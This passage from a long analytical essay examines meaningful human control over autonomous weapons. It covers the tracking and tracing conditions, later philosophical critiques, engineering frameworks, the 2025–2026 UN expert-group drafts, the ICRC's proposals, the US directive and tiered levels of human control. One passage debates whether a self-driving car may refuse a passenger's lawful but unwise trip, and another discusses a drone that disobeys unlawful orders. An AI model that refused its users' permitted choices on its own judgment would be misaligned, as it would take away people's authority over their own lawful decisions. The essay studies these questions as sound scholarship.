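Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to groups of people who work with machines. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems, and pilots normally defer to them in a split-second emergency. A pilot who didn't check beforehand that his equipment would let him do his duty may be responsible for a collision he can no longer prevent. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so responsibility may trace back to one of them. Designers have a duty to build systems that users can check.

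The condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets both of these requirements:

1. She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

It isn't enough for one person to meet the first requirement and a colleague to meet the second.

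### Whose reasons the drone follows, and who answers for it

When the drone hit the minibus, it followed nobody's relevant reasons. The officer wanted to destroy military trucks, the operator would have spared the minibus, and the law protected its passengers. But one strike doesn't show whether the drone generally tracks these reasons. If it mistakes a minibus for a truck only in very rare conditions, it may still meet a reasonable threshold. If it makes this mistake every evening at dusk, it doesn't meet the threshold on this road at that hour, although it might in the desert.

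The officer, the operator and the law agree about the minibus, but people's reasons often conflict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the reasons must be human. A system may fail to track its operator's reasons and still meet the tracking condition if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, lawmakers or others. For example, a self-driving car may follow the traffic rules against the wishes of a passenger in a hurry. Which reasons are relevant is a moral question, so two people can accept the tracking condition and disagree about whether a particular drone meets it.

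We can apply tracing to the earlier case, in which the commander never read the tester's warning about dusk, which was on page 212 of a report. The tester understands the drone but thinks the commander is the one who must answer for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the drone can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, with programmers instead of a tester, and conclude that nobody satisfies the tracing condition and that there is a responsibility gap.

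In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, commanders overestimate an autonomous drone because they lack training or experience. A commander who had access to the full report was arguably "in the position to understand" the drone, and if so, its behaviour does trace to him. Whether it traces to him therefore depends on how much an army can expect a busy commander to find out. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will be able to judge all this just because official procedures require it.

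In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of the time would fail the tracking condition if allowed to start attacks unsupervised in an unpredictable environment. They left open that later weapons might meet it, given better technology, better training and the right restrictions. Changing a system's surroundings can also help it meet the condition. For example, a car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself.

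### Control without a stop button, and a stop button without control

An officer might satisfy both conditions with a weapon that nobody can stop. Suppose he sends a drone without a radio link on a ten-minute flight over a desert road. Tests have shown that it attacks military trucks and reliably turns away from buses, ambulances and people with raised hands. He has trained with it, knows its weaknesses and accepts that he will have to answer for what it does. The drone's behaviour tracks the reasons likely to matter during the flight and traces to him.

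If the two governments agree to a ceasefire after five minutes, the drone can't respond to it. Meeting both conditions also doesn't prove that the drone is under meaningful human control, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call them necessary but don't claim they are sufficient. But the two philosophers hold that a controller need not be close to the action in space or time, so they probably wouldn't disqualify the drone just for lacking a radio link.

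In the country road case, by contrast, both conditions fail if the drone picks out vehicles by the dust they raise and nobody in the chain both understands this and expects to answer for it. They fail even though the operator has an abort button. The button could still help, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the people who work with a machine as part of the system. If the operator stopped nearly every wrong dive, she and the drone together might track the relevant reasons. On this account, a veto contributes to control to the extent that it makes the whole system respond better to reasons.

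### What people want and what they have reason to do

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They think the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and the tracing condition because she knows exactly what she is doing. Meaningful human control in their sense therefore doesn't guarantee decent conduct, though in this case it does mean that someone can be blamed.

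In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that the account is ambiguous between two kinds of reason. A *motivating reason* is the belief and desire from which someone acts, while a *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry has a motivating reason. If it isn't going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it. Veluwenkamp finds that other writers often describe tracking in terms of intentions and plans. On that reading, a system satisfies the tracking condition by doing what people want, even when they are mistaken.

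He argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is meant to explain why someone with an irresistible addiction isn't in control. An addict acts on a belief and a desire, since she wants a high and believes that the drug will give her one, but she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would count as in control. An account of control over machines that relies on this theory for its plausibility must therefore also define tracking in terms of normative reasons.

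This reading seems to reverse the verdict on the unlawful attack. The weapon doesn't respond to the facts that count against attacking, so it fails the tracking condition even if it does exactly what the commander intends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could keep their verdict by counting her actual aims as the relevant reasons. But then a weapon would also track the reasons of a commander who was drugged or deluded, and they would need the tracing condition to exclude that case.

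In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) doubts that a system should follow normative reasons alone. He imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. The plan is terrible, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse the trip, whereas it could rightly refuse to drive over a neighbour's flower bed. Veluwenkamp could reply that people's right to decide where they go is itself a strong normative reason for the car to obey. Kozlovski also discusses a proposal to fix in advance which reasons a car may consider, so that it checks where it is driving but not why the passenger wants to go there.

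### Reasons that everyone shares

Some defenders of tracking also use it to work out who is responsible. They say that if a car responds to the driver's reasons, the driver controls it and is responsible for what it does. Veluwenkamp points out that this works only if the driver has reasons of her own.

A woman may have a reason to visit an old man because he is her father. That reason is *agent-relative*, since a stranger doesn't share it. If the only reason for the visit is the happiness it would produce, the reason is *agent-neutral*, and anyone who could produce as much happiness by visiting him has it too. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral. The driver, the manufacturer and the regulator then have the same reason to want a car to avoid a cyclist, and the fact that it swerves reveals nothing about which of them controls it. Veluwenkamp sets out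 the conflict as an argument:

1. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in identifying that person.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking can't play this part.
4. The account is therefore incompatible with moral theories on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

He describes three solutions. Defenders could reject those theories, but many philosophers accept them. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they would lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. He prefers the third solution, which is to give up the second premise and let tracing alone determine who is responsible. This fits the account well, because tracing is already meant to identify a responsible person. But tracking then becomes a condition on how a system behaves and no longer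 helps to identify who controls it.

### A well-behaved machine or a controlling person

That result strengthens a simpler objection. A drone that always responded to good moral reasons would behave well, but a person would not necessarily be controlling it. The word "human" in "meaningful human control" would then describe only the style of control, not who exercises it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracking was never meant to be sufficient by itself, and that tracing also requires a person who understands the machine and takes responsibility for it. However, someone can understand a machine and accept the blame for it while having little influence on what it does. For example, an officer might decide whether a drone flies but be unable to change the settings its designers chose, which determine how it responds to a minibus.

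A better answer is that tracking, like Kelley's modal condition, requires a system's behaviour to vary with what people want. If the officer decides to spare fuel tankers and the drone then spares them, its behaviour depends on him, and this dependence is a real form of control.

But the answer works best for motivating reasons, which Veluwenkamp rejects. A drone that responded perfectly to normative reasons would take account of the officer's decision only where it affected what the drone ought to do. If he ordered it to bomb an occupied hospital, it would not carry out the order. Many people would prefer such a drone, but he would have less control over it than over one that obeyed him. A compromise would be a drone that follows the officer's decisions within the limits set by normative reasons, which is roughly what armies expect of a lieutenant. Testers would have to check separately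 that it changes its behaviour when the officer changes a lawful order and that it does not carry out an unlawful one.

Under the tracking condition, a machine can respond to moral reasons without valuing anything, just as a thermometer tracks the temperature without understanding heat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for moral understanding in the people who design and use the system.

### When the reasons don't settle what to do

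Even if everyone agreed on which reasons count, those reasons might support more than one course of action without making any of them the best. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't.

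Kozlovski argues that existing proposals for tracking don't deal with such cases. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, for example, order reasons on a *proximity scale*, from those closest to an action to more distant ones such as general plans and social norms. Under their sample rule, a self-driving car may follow a closer reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy takes manual control of her car and then fails to slow down for an obstruction. Her wish to steer now conflicts with safety, so the car takes over again.

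The rule gives a sensible result for Lucy, but Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to calculate an answer for an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages. The officer could negotiate with them or punish them, and justice, deterrence and reconciliation favour different choices. Software could give each consideration a number and add them up, but the numbers would be more precise than the reasons they stand for.

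Defenders of tracking might reply that a system need only avoid the options that the reasons rule out. If the reasons favour neither of two patients who need an organ, a program that recommends either one still tracks those reasons. That seems right for a single transplant, but a program that always recommends the younger patient in such cases applies to hundreds of people a policy that perhaps nobody chose.

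The doctor who follows the program also has a problem, because she may be responsible in one sense but not another. Kozlovski distinguishes accountability (whether others can fairly blame her), answerability (whether she can explain the decision) and attributability (whether it expresses her values). Suppose the program reports that it chose patient A because of his age. This may be enough to show that it didn't rely on a forbidden reason, and so to settle whether she deserves blame for accepting its advice. But she still can't explain why A's age mattered more than everything that favoured B. If that depended on a weighting she never saw, the decision doesn't express her values either.

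Kozlovski suggests some remedies but leaves their development to later research. A program could flag these cases and hand them to a person, though the program might be of little use if such cases are common. Designers could choose one precise meaning for a vague standard. Another idea draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that a person facing such a choice can create a new reason for one option by committing herself to it. A doctor might do that, but it is hard to see how a program could do it on her behalf.

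### Turning the account into engineering requirements

Engineers can't build a system from the instruction to respond to moral reasons, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translate tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work towards. The researchers, who come from engineering, computer science, philosophy and design, developed the properties by discussing what would make tracking and tracing achievable. They illustrate the properties with a self-driving car and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews. The last column of the table applies the properties to the drone.

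| Property | What it requires | On the country road |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral domain | People define the situations in which the system may operate, including the moral limits, and the system stays within them | The drone flies only in daylight and away from civilian traffic |
| Compatible representations | People and machine have matching pictures of the task and of each other's abilities and limits | The operator knows what a red frame means, and the drone allows for how long she needs to judge it |
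| Ability and authority | The responsible people can actually influence the system | She has enough time and a clear enough picture to use the abort button |
| Links to human decisions | Investigators can connect what the system does to decisions by people who knew they were responsible | The records show who allowed flights at dusk, and that person knew what was at stake |

The first property extends the car industry's concept of an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions, such as types of road and weather, for which engineers designed a car's automation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expand the concept to cover what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can drive a nail or injure a person, but normally only the first use is acceptable. The researchers admit that the moral boundary will stay blurred, because people disagree about morals and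 can't measure every relevant consideration.

For the third property, they adopt a rule from Flemisch and colleagues that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A driver may have final authority over a self-driving car but be unable to exercise that authority because she has lost track of the traffic or is out of practice. A manager who just signs off on the hiring software's recommendations is in much the same position. Kozlovski similarly argues that, in the case of the Uber crash in Tempe, declaring the safety driver responsible wouldn't have satisfied the tracing condition, which also requires suitable training and a car that makes it feasible to act on that responsibility.

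The fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition because it requires a record that others can inspect. People must know at the time of a decision that they are responsible for its effects, and investigators must be able to trace a harm back to the decisions that led to it.

According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that completely lacks even one of the four properties isn't under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four may not be either. Each property is a matter of degree, and the researchers don't specify how much is enough. An official who has to approve or reject a weapon would therefore learn which properties to examine but not how much of each to require.

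*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) tries to bring together the different attempts to put meaningful human control into practice. It draws general principles from existing work, including research on defence, driving and healthcare, and uses them to build a framework meant for any autonomous system. The framework sorts the parts of a system, and the people and processes connected with them, by how close they are to the technology. A driver is close to a car's behaviour, while its designers, regulators and society influence it from further away. Calvert criticizes an earlier framework for autonomous weapons because it considers only the operator. In the country road case, a wider view would also include the tester who wrote page 212 and the officer who marked out the search area.

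### What researchers have measured

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues did not measure their four properties in a working system, and they leave the choice of metrics to each application. Calvert's principles likewise combine earlier ideas and don't come from trials. But Calvert describes a method from 2024 that scores automated driving on the tracing condition. It identifies the parts of the driving system, including the driver, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic, and evaluates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Such a score could help engineers compare two designs, but it wouldn't show whether the car responds properly when a cyclist appears, which falls under the tracking condition.

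Nozick's test suggests a way to measure tracking directly. Testers could change one morally important fact, keep everything else the same, and see whether the system's behaviour changes as it should. Suppose they show the drone's software 100 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair have the same road, light and dust, but one has a military truck and the other a minibus. In 70 pairs the software attacks the truck and spares the minibus, in 25 it attacks both, and in 5 it attacks neither. It makes the right choice in 170 of the 200 scenes, or 85%, but it responds to the difference that matters in only 70% of the pairs. Further pairs could test whether it responds to a red cross on the truck or to raised hands. Someone would still have to decide which differences ought to matter.

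Experiments on human supervision have measured something close to the third property, though mostly in artificial tasks. In Yan's study, the people who had to approve every action had more authority than they were able to use, which violates the rule that authority shouldn't exceed ability.

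## What rules on autonomous weapons require

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Armies that use them still have to follow international humanitarian law, which requires them to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions before an attack. The law places these duties on people, but it doesn't specify how much control over a weapon they need to fulfill these duties.

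Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or needlessly injurious. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a rule that all the others want.

### The expert group's draft

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, drafted "elements of an instrument", wording that could later go into a treaty or a non-binding document. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of 18 December 2025, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the target parameters. The drone over the country road is therefore an autonomous weapon under this draft, even though an officer marked out the road.

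The experts mainly demand "context-appropriate human judgement and control", enough to ensure that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law. They list several measures states should take to provide it.

States should operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. This rule requires shared control and resembles the tracing condition. But tracing requires one person who both understands the weapon and knows that she must answer for it. A chain of command can exist without any such person, as in the case of the commander who never read page 212 of the test report. Other clauses reduce this risk by calling for realistic tests and for training in what the weapon can and can't do.

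The people responsible should also be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting its types of target, area of operation, flying time and number of attacks. This is mainly control in the intentional order, of the kind Wood defends. A related ban, which concerns productive control, forbids using a weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances. Using the hypothetical truck-hunting munition might comply with this ban in open desert but violate it near a town. The experts don't give a minimum success rate.

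Under another measure, a system shouldn't be able to significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time. That would rule out a drone that taught itself in mid-flight to attack white vans. If the drone learned between flights, an officer might comply by accepting each update with one click, although the draft separately calls for a legal review of changes that significantly affect targeting.

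Preventive control appears in a clause about switching the weapon off. Under this clause, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. The "and/or" means that a munition that blows itself up after an hour could comply even if nobody could deactivate it. Its timer would not protect people in a minibus that came along after forty minutes.

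A few clauses in the draft address how well people can use their authority. States should reduce automation bias "as much as possible" and provide interfaces that operators understand. The experiments on supervision bear most directly on these clauses, which are among the vaguest. The draft does not require a person to approve each attack.

### What governments changed in September 2026

The experts' draft of July 2026 kept much of this structure. Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), lists four measures in its paragraph on human control: oversight by a chain of command, limits on operations, assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon.

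The group adopted its final report by consensus a few days later, after late changes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The final version no longer refers to ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

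Those words matter for different kinds of control. An officer needs predictability and reliability for productive control. An operator who sees a red frame needs some explanation of it to judge whether to press abort, and investigators need traceability to connect a strike to someone's decision. The loss of "design and development" also matters, because designers decide whether a weapon goes ahead with a strike when the operator doesn't respond.

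The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained at a later preparatory meeting that, despite the experts' deletions, the report still requires control and human judgment, with measures for exercising them (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). It also still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects. The report therefore still contains some demand for productive control, though in less specific words.

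According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair also explained that the group understood its definition to depend on a weapon's capability, whatever its designers intended. He then distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation identified by the people planning the attack, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. Only the second clearly brings a weapon under the definition. A salvo fired at one column of tanks may therefore fall outside it, while a drone told to find military trucks falls inside. This distinction is close to the one between an intention that already picks out the targets and one that specifies only their type. It is less clear how it fits with the chair's point about capability, which is a property of the weapon, because whether planners have identified a formation depends on the particular attack.

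### The review conference and the General Assembly

The CCW's member states met in Geneva in November 2026 for their five-yearly review conference. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

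The new mandate falls between the positions that governments brought to Geneva. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), the United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, while at least 50 states wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The mandate sets a short timetable but leaves open whether the rules will be binding, and it doesn't itself require any particular form of human control over weapons.

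A month earlier, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The Assembly votes by majority, so a few opponents can't block such a call, but its resolutions don't bind armies.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC wants a treaty with two bans and further restrictions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. It also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whether a person's presence triggers the weapon or the target profile represents a person.

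The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. Better sensors might reduce that risk, as Wood argues about raised hands, but they would not address the ICRC's other reasons. Police forces might adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups might also acquire or modify them for crimes.

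For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limiting the targets to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target in that time. The December draft restricted these weapons to "military objects", but the July draft omitted the restriction, and the ICRC wants to restore it in its own wording.

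This rule would have protected the baker whose white van the learning drone destroyed. The enemy's ammunition vans were military objectives only because of their use, so an army could have attacked them only with a weapon whose target a person chooses. The rule would have done less to protect the minibus, because the officer had aimed the drone at military trucks, and limiting what people may aim at doesn't prevent camera errors.

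The ICRC's position also does not ensure that a person decides on each death. A weapon that targets a tank or warship may kill the crew without anyone having considered them individually. The proposed ban therefore fits the fail-safe role of human control better than the view that a moral agent must decide who dies.

### The American directive

The United States has had its own policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several of its other provisions are more concrete.

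The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else to break off or get further input from an operator. The first requirement is for control in the intentional order. The second works like an approval rule once the weapon reaches the limits of its plan, because it may not continue the attack unless an operator responds. The directive also requires realistic testing, an interface that trained operators can understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

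Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the armed forces receive them. Some supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against fast or massed attacks don't need this review, as long as they select only objects, not people, as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. An American administration can revise the directive without any other government's consent.

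The table sorts the main provisions by the kind of control each primarily requires. The rows on the UN draft follow its December 2025 version.

| Text | What it requires | Main kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| UN draft: effects | People can anticipate and limit what the weapon does | Productive |
| UN draft: limits | People restrict targets, area, time and number of attacks | Intentional order |
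| UN draft: parameters | The system doesn't significantly change its mission without a human | Intentional order |
| UN draft: switching off | A person can deactivate the weapon, or it disables itself | Preventive, but only in the first case |
| UN draft: command | A responsible chain of command assesses the law | Shared |
| UN draft: people | Training, clear interfaces, less automation bias | Supports preventive and shared control |
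| UN final report, September 2026 | Control and human judgment, with fewer conditions on the weapon itself | Mixed |
| Review conference, November 2026 | The expert group develops an instrument within two years | None yet |
| General Assembly committee, October 2026 | States negotiate an instrument | Depends on the instrument |
| ICRC: people | No autonomous weapon targets people | Leaves the choice of human targets to people |
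| ICRC: objects | Only military objectives by nature | Intentional order |
| US directive: limits | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or stops or asks | Intentional order and preventive |
| US directive: testing | Realistic tests before use | Productive |
| US directive: review | Senior officials approve most new weapons | Shared |

### "Judgment", "context-appropriate" and "meaningful"

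American officials prefer "judgment" to "control" because they think a person can have one without the other. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, the United States argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve the machine's recommendations may control the weapon while exercising hardly any judgment. Article 36 uses nearly the same example to argue for meaningful human control. The United States instead concludes from it that people can exercise judgment in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon without controlling it by hand.

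Suppose an officer spends a day studying the country road, limits the drone to military trucks and sends it out for forty minutes without a radio link. Under the American wording, he has probably exercised judgment, though it's unclear whether the level was appropriate for this road. Under Article 36's original demand for control over each attack, he has not done enough, because nobody considers the particular vehicle when the drone finds it. Wood would call the control meaningful if the officer knew the drone well. So replacing "appropriate" with "meaningful" in a treaty wouldn't settle the case unless the treaty also defined the word.

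Governments can use the term "context-appropriate" to agree that the control required differs between a desert and a town, while still disagreeing about whether anyone must be able to act after launch. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the talks asked whether the term allows control to be indirect, for instance before the system selects a target. Human Rights Watch (2025) accepted that control need not be absolute, but found the question difficult to answer without an explanation of what "direct" and "indirect" meant.

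On the last day of the talks, Türkiye's delegate said that "control and human judgment" doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use and creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. She also understood the clause on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorized. On this reading, a weapon's forty-minute flight without a radio link is acceptable if it otherwise complies with the law.

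Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the phrase that Türkiye and the chair used at the end, it clearly attaches only to "judgment", so a government could argue that software may provide the control while a person provides the judgment. That would be a strained reading of a document meant to keep people responsible, but a treaty could exclude it by repeating "human" before "control".

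The more important difference between the terms is that the draft calls for human control in order to comply with the law, while "meaningful human control" can also express the view that only a moral agent should decide to kill. If a machine one day complied with the law more reliably on its own, the draft's purpose would give no reason to keep a person involved, but this view still would. When governments deleted the reference to ethical considerations in September, they removed a possible basis for that argument from the text.

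A government may reject the word "meaningful" because, if a treaty left it undefined, other states could claim that missile defences already in service were unlawful. Supporters of the word can point to other undefined terms in humanitarian law, but a navy that relies on such missile defences may not want to wait for a court to interpret this one.

### Reasons for and against a treaty

Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different commitments. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. In November, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations.

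Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that technology leaves no time for another round of general discussion. It wants legal clarity and fears that many separate national interpretations would undermine international law. Another delegation, quoted in a United Nations transcript, wanted to keep the concept of human control because it helps determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon violates the law. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

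At the preparatory meeting, Russia restated its view that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and said it saw no convincing argument for additional bans. It thinks these weapons can reduce the harm of war. It accepts human control as an important element of compliance, but wants each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. Türkiye doesn't want the experts' text to become a step towards a treaty or to restrict legitimate research and industry. It also doesn't want new wording to commit it to obligations from treaties it hasn't joined.

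The United States prefers national guidelines to binding international rules. According to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States sought flexibility in September even in the non-binding text, including on human judgment. In earlier rounds, it had argued that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians. In November, Israel also opposed the proposed path to a treaty. Britain and China welcomed the September report and asked for a new mandate that others could support, but did not commit to binding rules at that meeting.

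Russia is right that existing law already forbids a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. But that rule concerns the weapon's effects on people and doesn't set a level of human supervision, so armies can claim to follow it while supervising their weapons to very different degrees. If each state chooses its own methods, outsiders may learn that the control was inadequate only after a weapon has killed the wrong people. A treaty could set a minimum level of control in advance.

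Autonomy could plausibly protect civilians in some weapons, such as one that steers more accurately than a pilot. This is a better argument for exceptions to a treaty than for having no treaty, since governments could permit the uses in which the benefit has been shown. Opponents of a treaty have a stronger argument against fixed rules, because requiring human approval for every attack would forbid some missile defences that save lives.

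A treaty on autonomous weapons may be weak if it is written by consensus in the CCW, but one written outside the CCW may lack the main producers of these weapons. Governments negotiated the Ottawa Convention on landmines outside the CCW, and the United States never ratified it. WGCU notes that the United States still stopped deploying mines over time and reduced its stocks, so a treaty may influence states that haven't joined it. One case is limited evidence, and commanders may find autonomous drones harder to give up than mines.

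### Five levels of human control

A treaty could also set different levels of control for different weapons and rely less on the word "appropriate". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose this in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics. They start from three roles a person might have: preventing errors, being accountable, and ensuring that a moral agent decides. They then ask two design questions: how to ensure that people are properly trained and have usable equipment and, most importantly in their view, which decisions only a human may make.

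They answer the second question with a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person considers a target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets without further human involvement.

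The third level is an approval rule and the fourth a veto rule. At the fifth, people are out of the loop.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use "if-then" rules to match levels of human control to circumstances. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the weapon, including whether the weapon attacks or defends, whether civilians are nearby and how predictable the weapon is. The "then" part sets the level of control that people must keep. The strictest level is the default, so an army that wants to use a lower one must show that an agreed exception applies. Under a requirement of "context-appropriate" control, critics may instead have to show that the army chose too little control.

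The scale makes a treaty easier to apply, but it has the same weakness as the loop terms. Someone who approves a target in two seconds ranks higher on it than an officer who spends a day choosing a patch of empty desert and then loses contact with the weapon. The evidence on supervision also suggests that training and equipment matter at least as much as who decides. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action still let many excessive ones through. An exception should therefore specify the time and information a person needs, as well as the level on the scale.

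### A ship under attack and a munition over a town

Suppose a warship in open water detects eight missiles that will all arrive in forty seconds. If an operator needs six seconds to approve each interception, she can approve only six in time, and the other two missiles will hit the ship even if interception is instant. In this case, a rule requiring level three would endanger the ship without protecting any civilians.

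The scheme could allow level four here, because the mission is defensive, the targets are objects, and few civilians are nearby. The crew would decide when to switch the system on, and the operator could stop it. Miller also accepts such a weapon when people can't judge each attacker but can halt the whole engagement.

The kinds of control point the same way on the ship, but each adds something to the rule:

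- For productive control, testers should show how often the system hits missiles in bad weather and large salvos.
- For preventive control, the operator needs a way to hold fire on a single object, such as an airliner.
- For control in the intentional order, officers should limit the system to objects that fly like missiles and threaten the ship, and reconsider the settings when the ship moves. In a busy strait under an air route, the "if" part of the exception may no longer hold.
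- Shared control requires that someone pass on information about civilian flights, which the crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked.

Suppose an army sends a loitering munition over a town to find enemy vehicles. The mission is offensive and civilians live there, so the default applies. A person would have to identify a particular vehicle, consider who is near it and start the attack. The munition could still steer itself to that vehicle.

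Studying the streets before launch helps an army less the longer the weapon flies. Suppose an officer knows that a square is empty at launch, and that civilian cars enter it at random, on average once every twenty minutes. The chance that at least one car arrives is about 10% during a two-minute flight and about 86% during a forty-minute flight.

Level one is not the best choice over the town for every kind of control. Someone who cared only about productive control would accept level five if tests in real streets showed that the software hit the right vehicles and spared civilians more often than people did. For preventive control, level four might be enough if the munition circled for a minute before each dive and the operator had a clear picture, but not if she had only four seconds. Control in the intentional order would require a person either to choose a particular vehicle before launch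 or to keep checking whether attacking it still makes sense. For shared control, it would be better if one person identified the vehicle and another answered the question about civilians.

A strict rule also has a military disadvantage. If the enemy jams the radio link, a munition at level one can't attack at all, and the enemy learns that jamming protects its vehicles. This is again the conflict between starting and stopping. Over a town, unlike on the ship, it seems acceptable to lose some lawful attacks to avoid killing families.

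The official texts would treat the munition less strictly than Amoroso and Tamburrini do. The ICRC's bans would forbid using it against individual soldiers, but not against tanks parked in the town if people could anticipate and limit its effects there. Under the December draft, an army could argue that a short flight, a small area and a self-destruct timer gave it enough control. The American directive would normally require senior officials to review such a weapon, and they could approve it without requiring a person to choose each tank.

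## What rules on automated decisions about people require

Decisions about credit, benefits, jobs and visas look easier to keep under human control than military strikes. A bank can usually take a day over a loan application, and an applicant it turns down can object, while an operator watching a munition over a town may have a minute to consider a vehicle. But these decisions are made in the thousands, and *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, warns that errors such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people.

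Suppose a lender gets 10,000 applications a year and refuses the 2,000 applicants whose credit scores are below 600. In 300 of these cases the score is wrong, mostly because someone else's debts are in the applicant's file. A clerk rereads every refusal and corrects half of the mistakes. This takes her 333 hours at ten minutes a file, or about nine weeks of full-time work, and 150 people still don't get a loan they should have had.

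### When a score is already a decision

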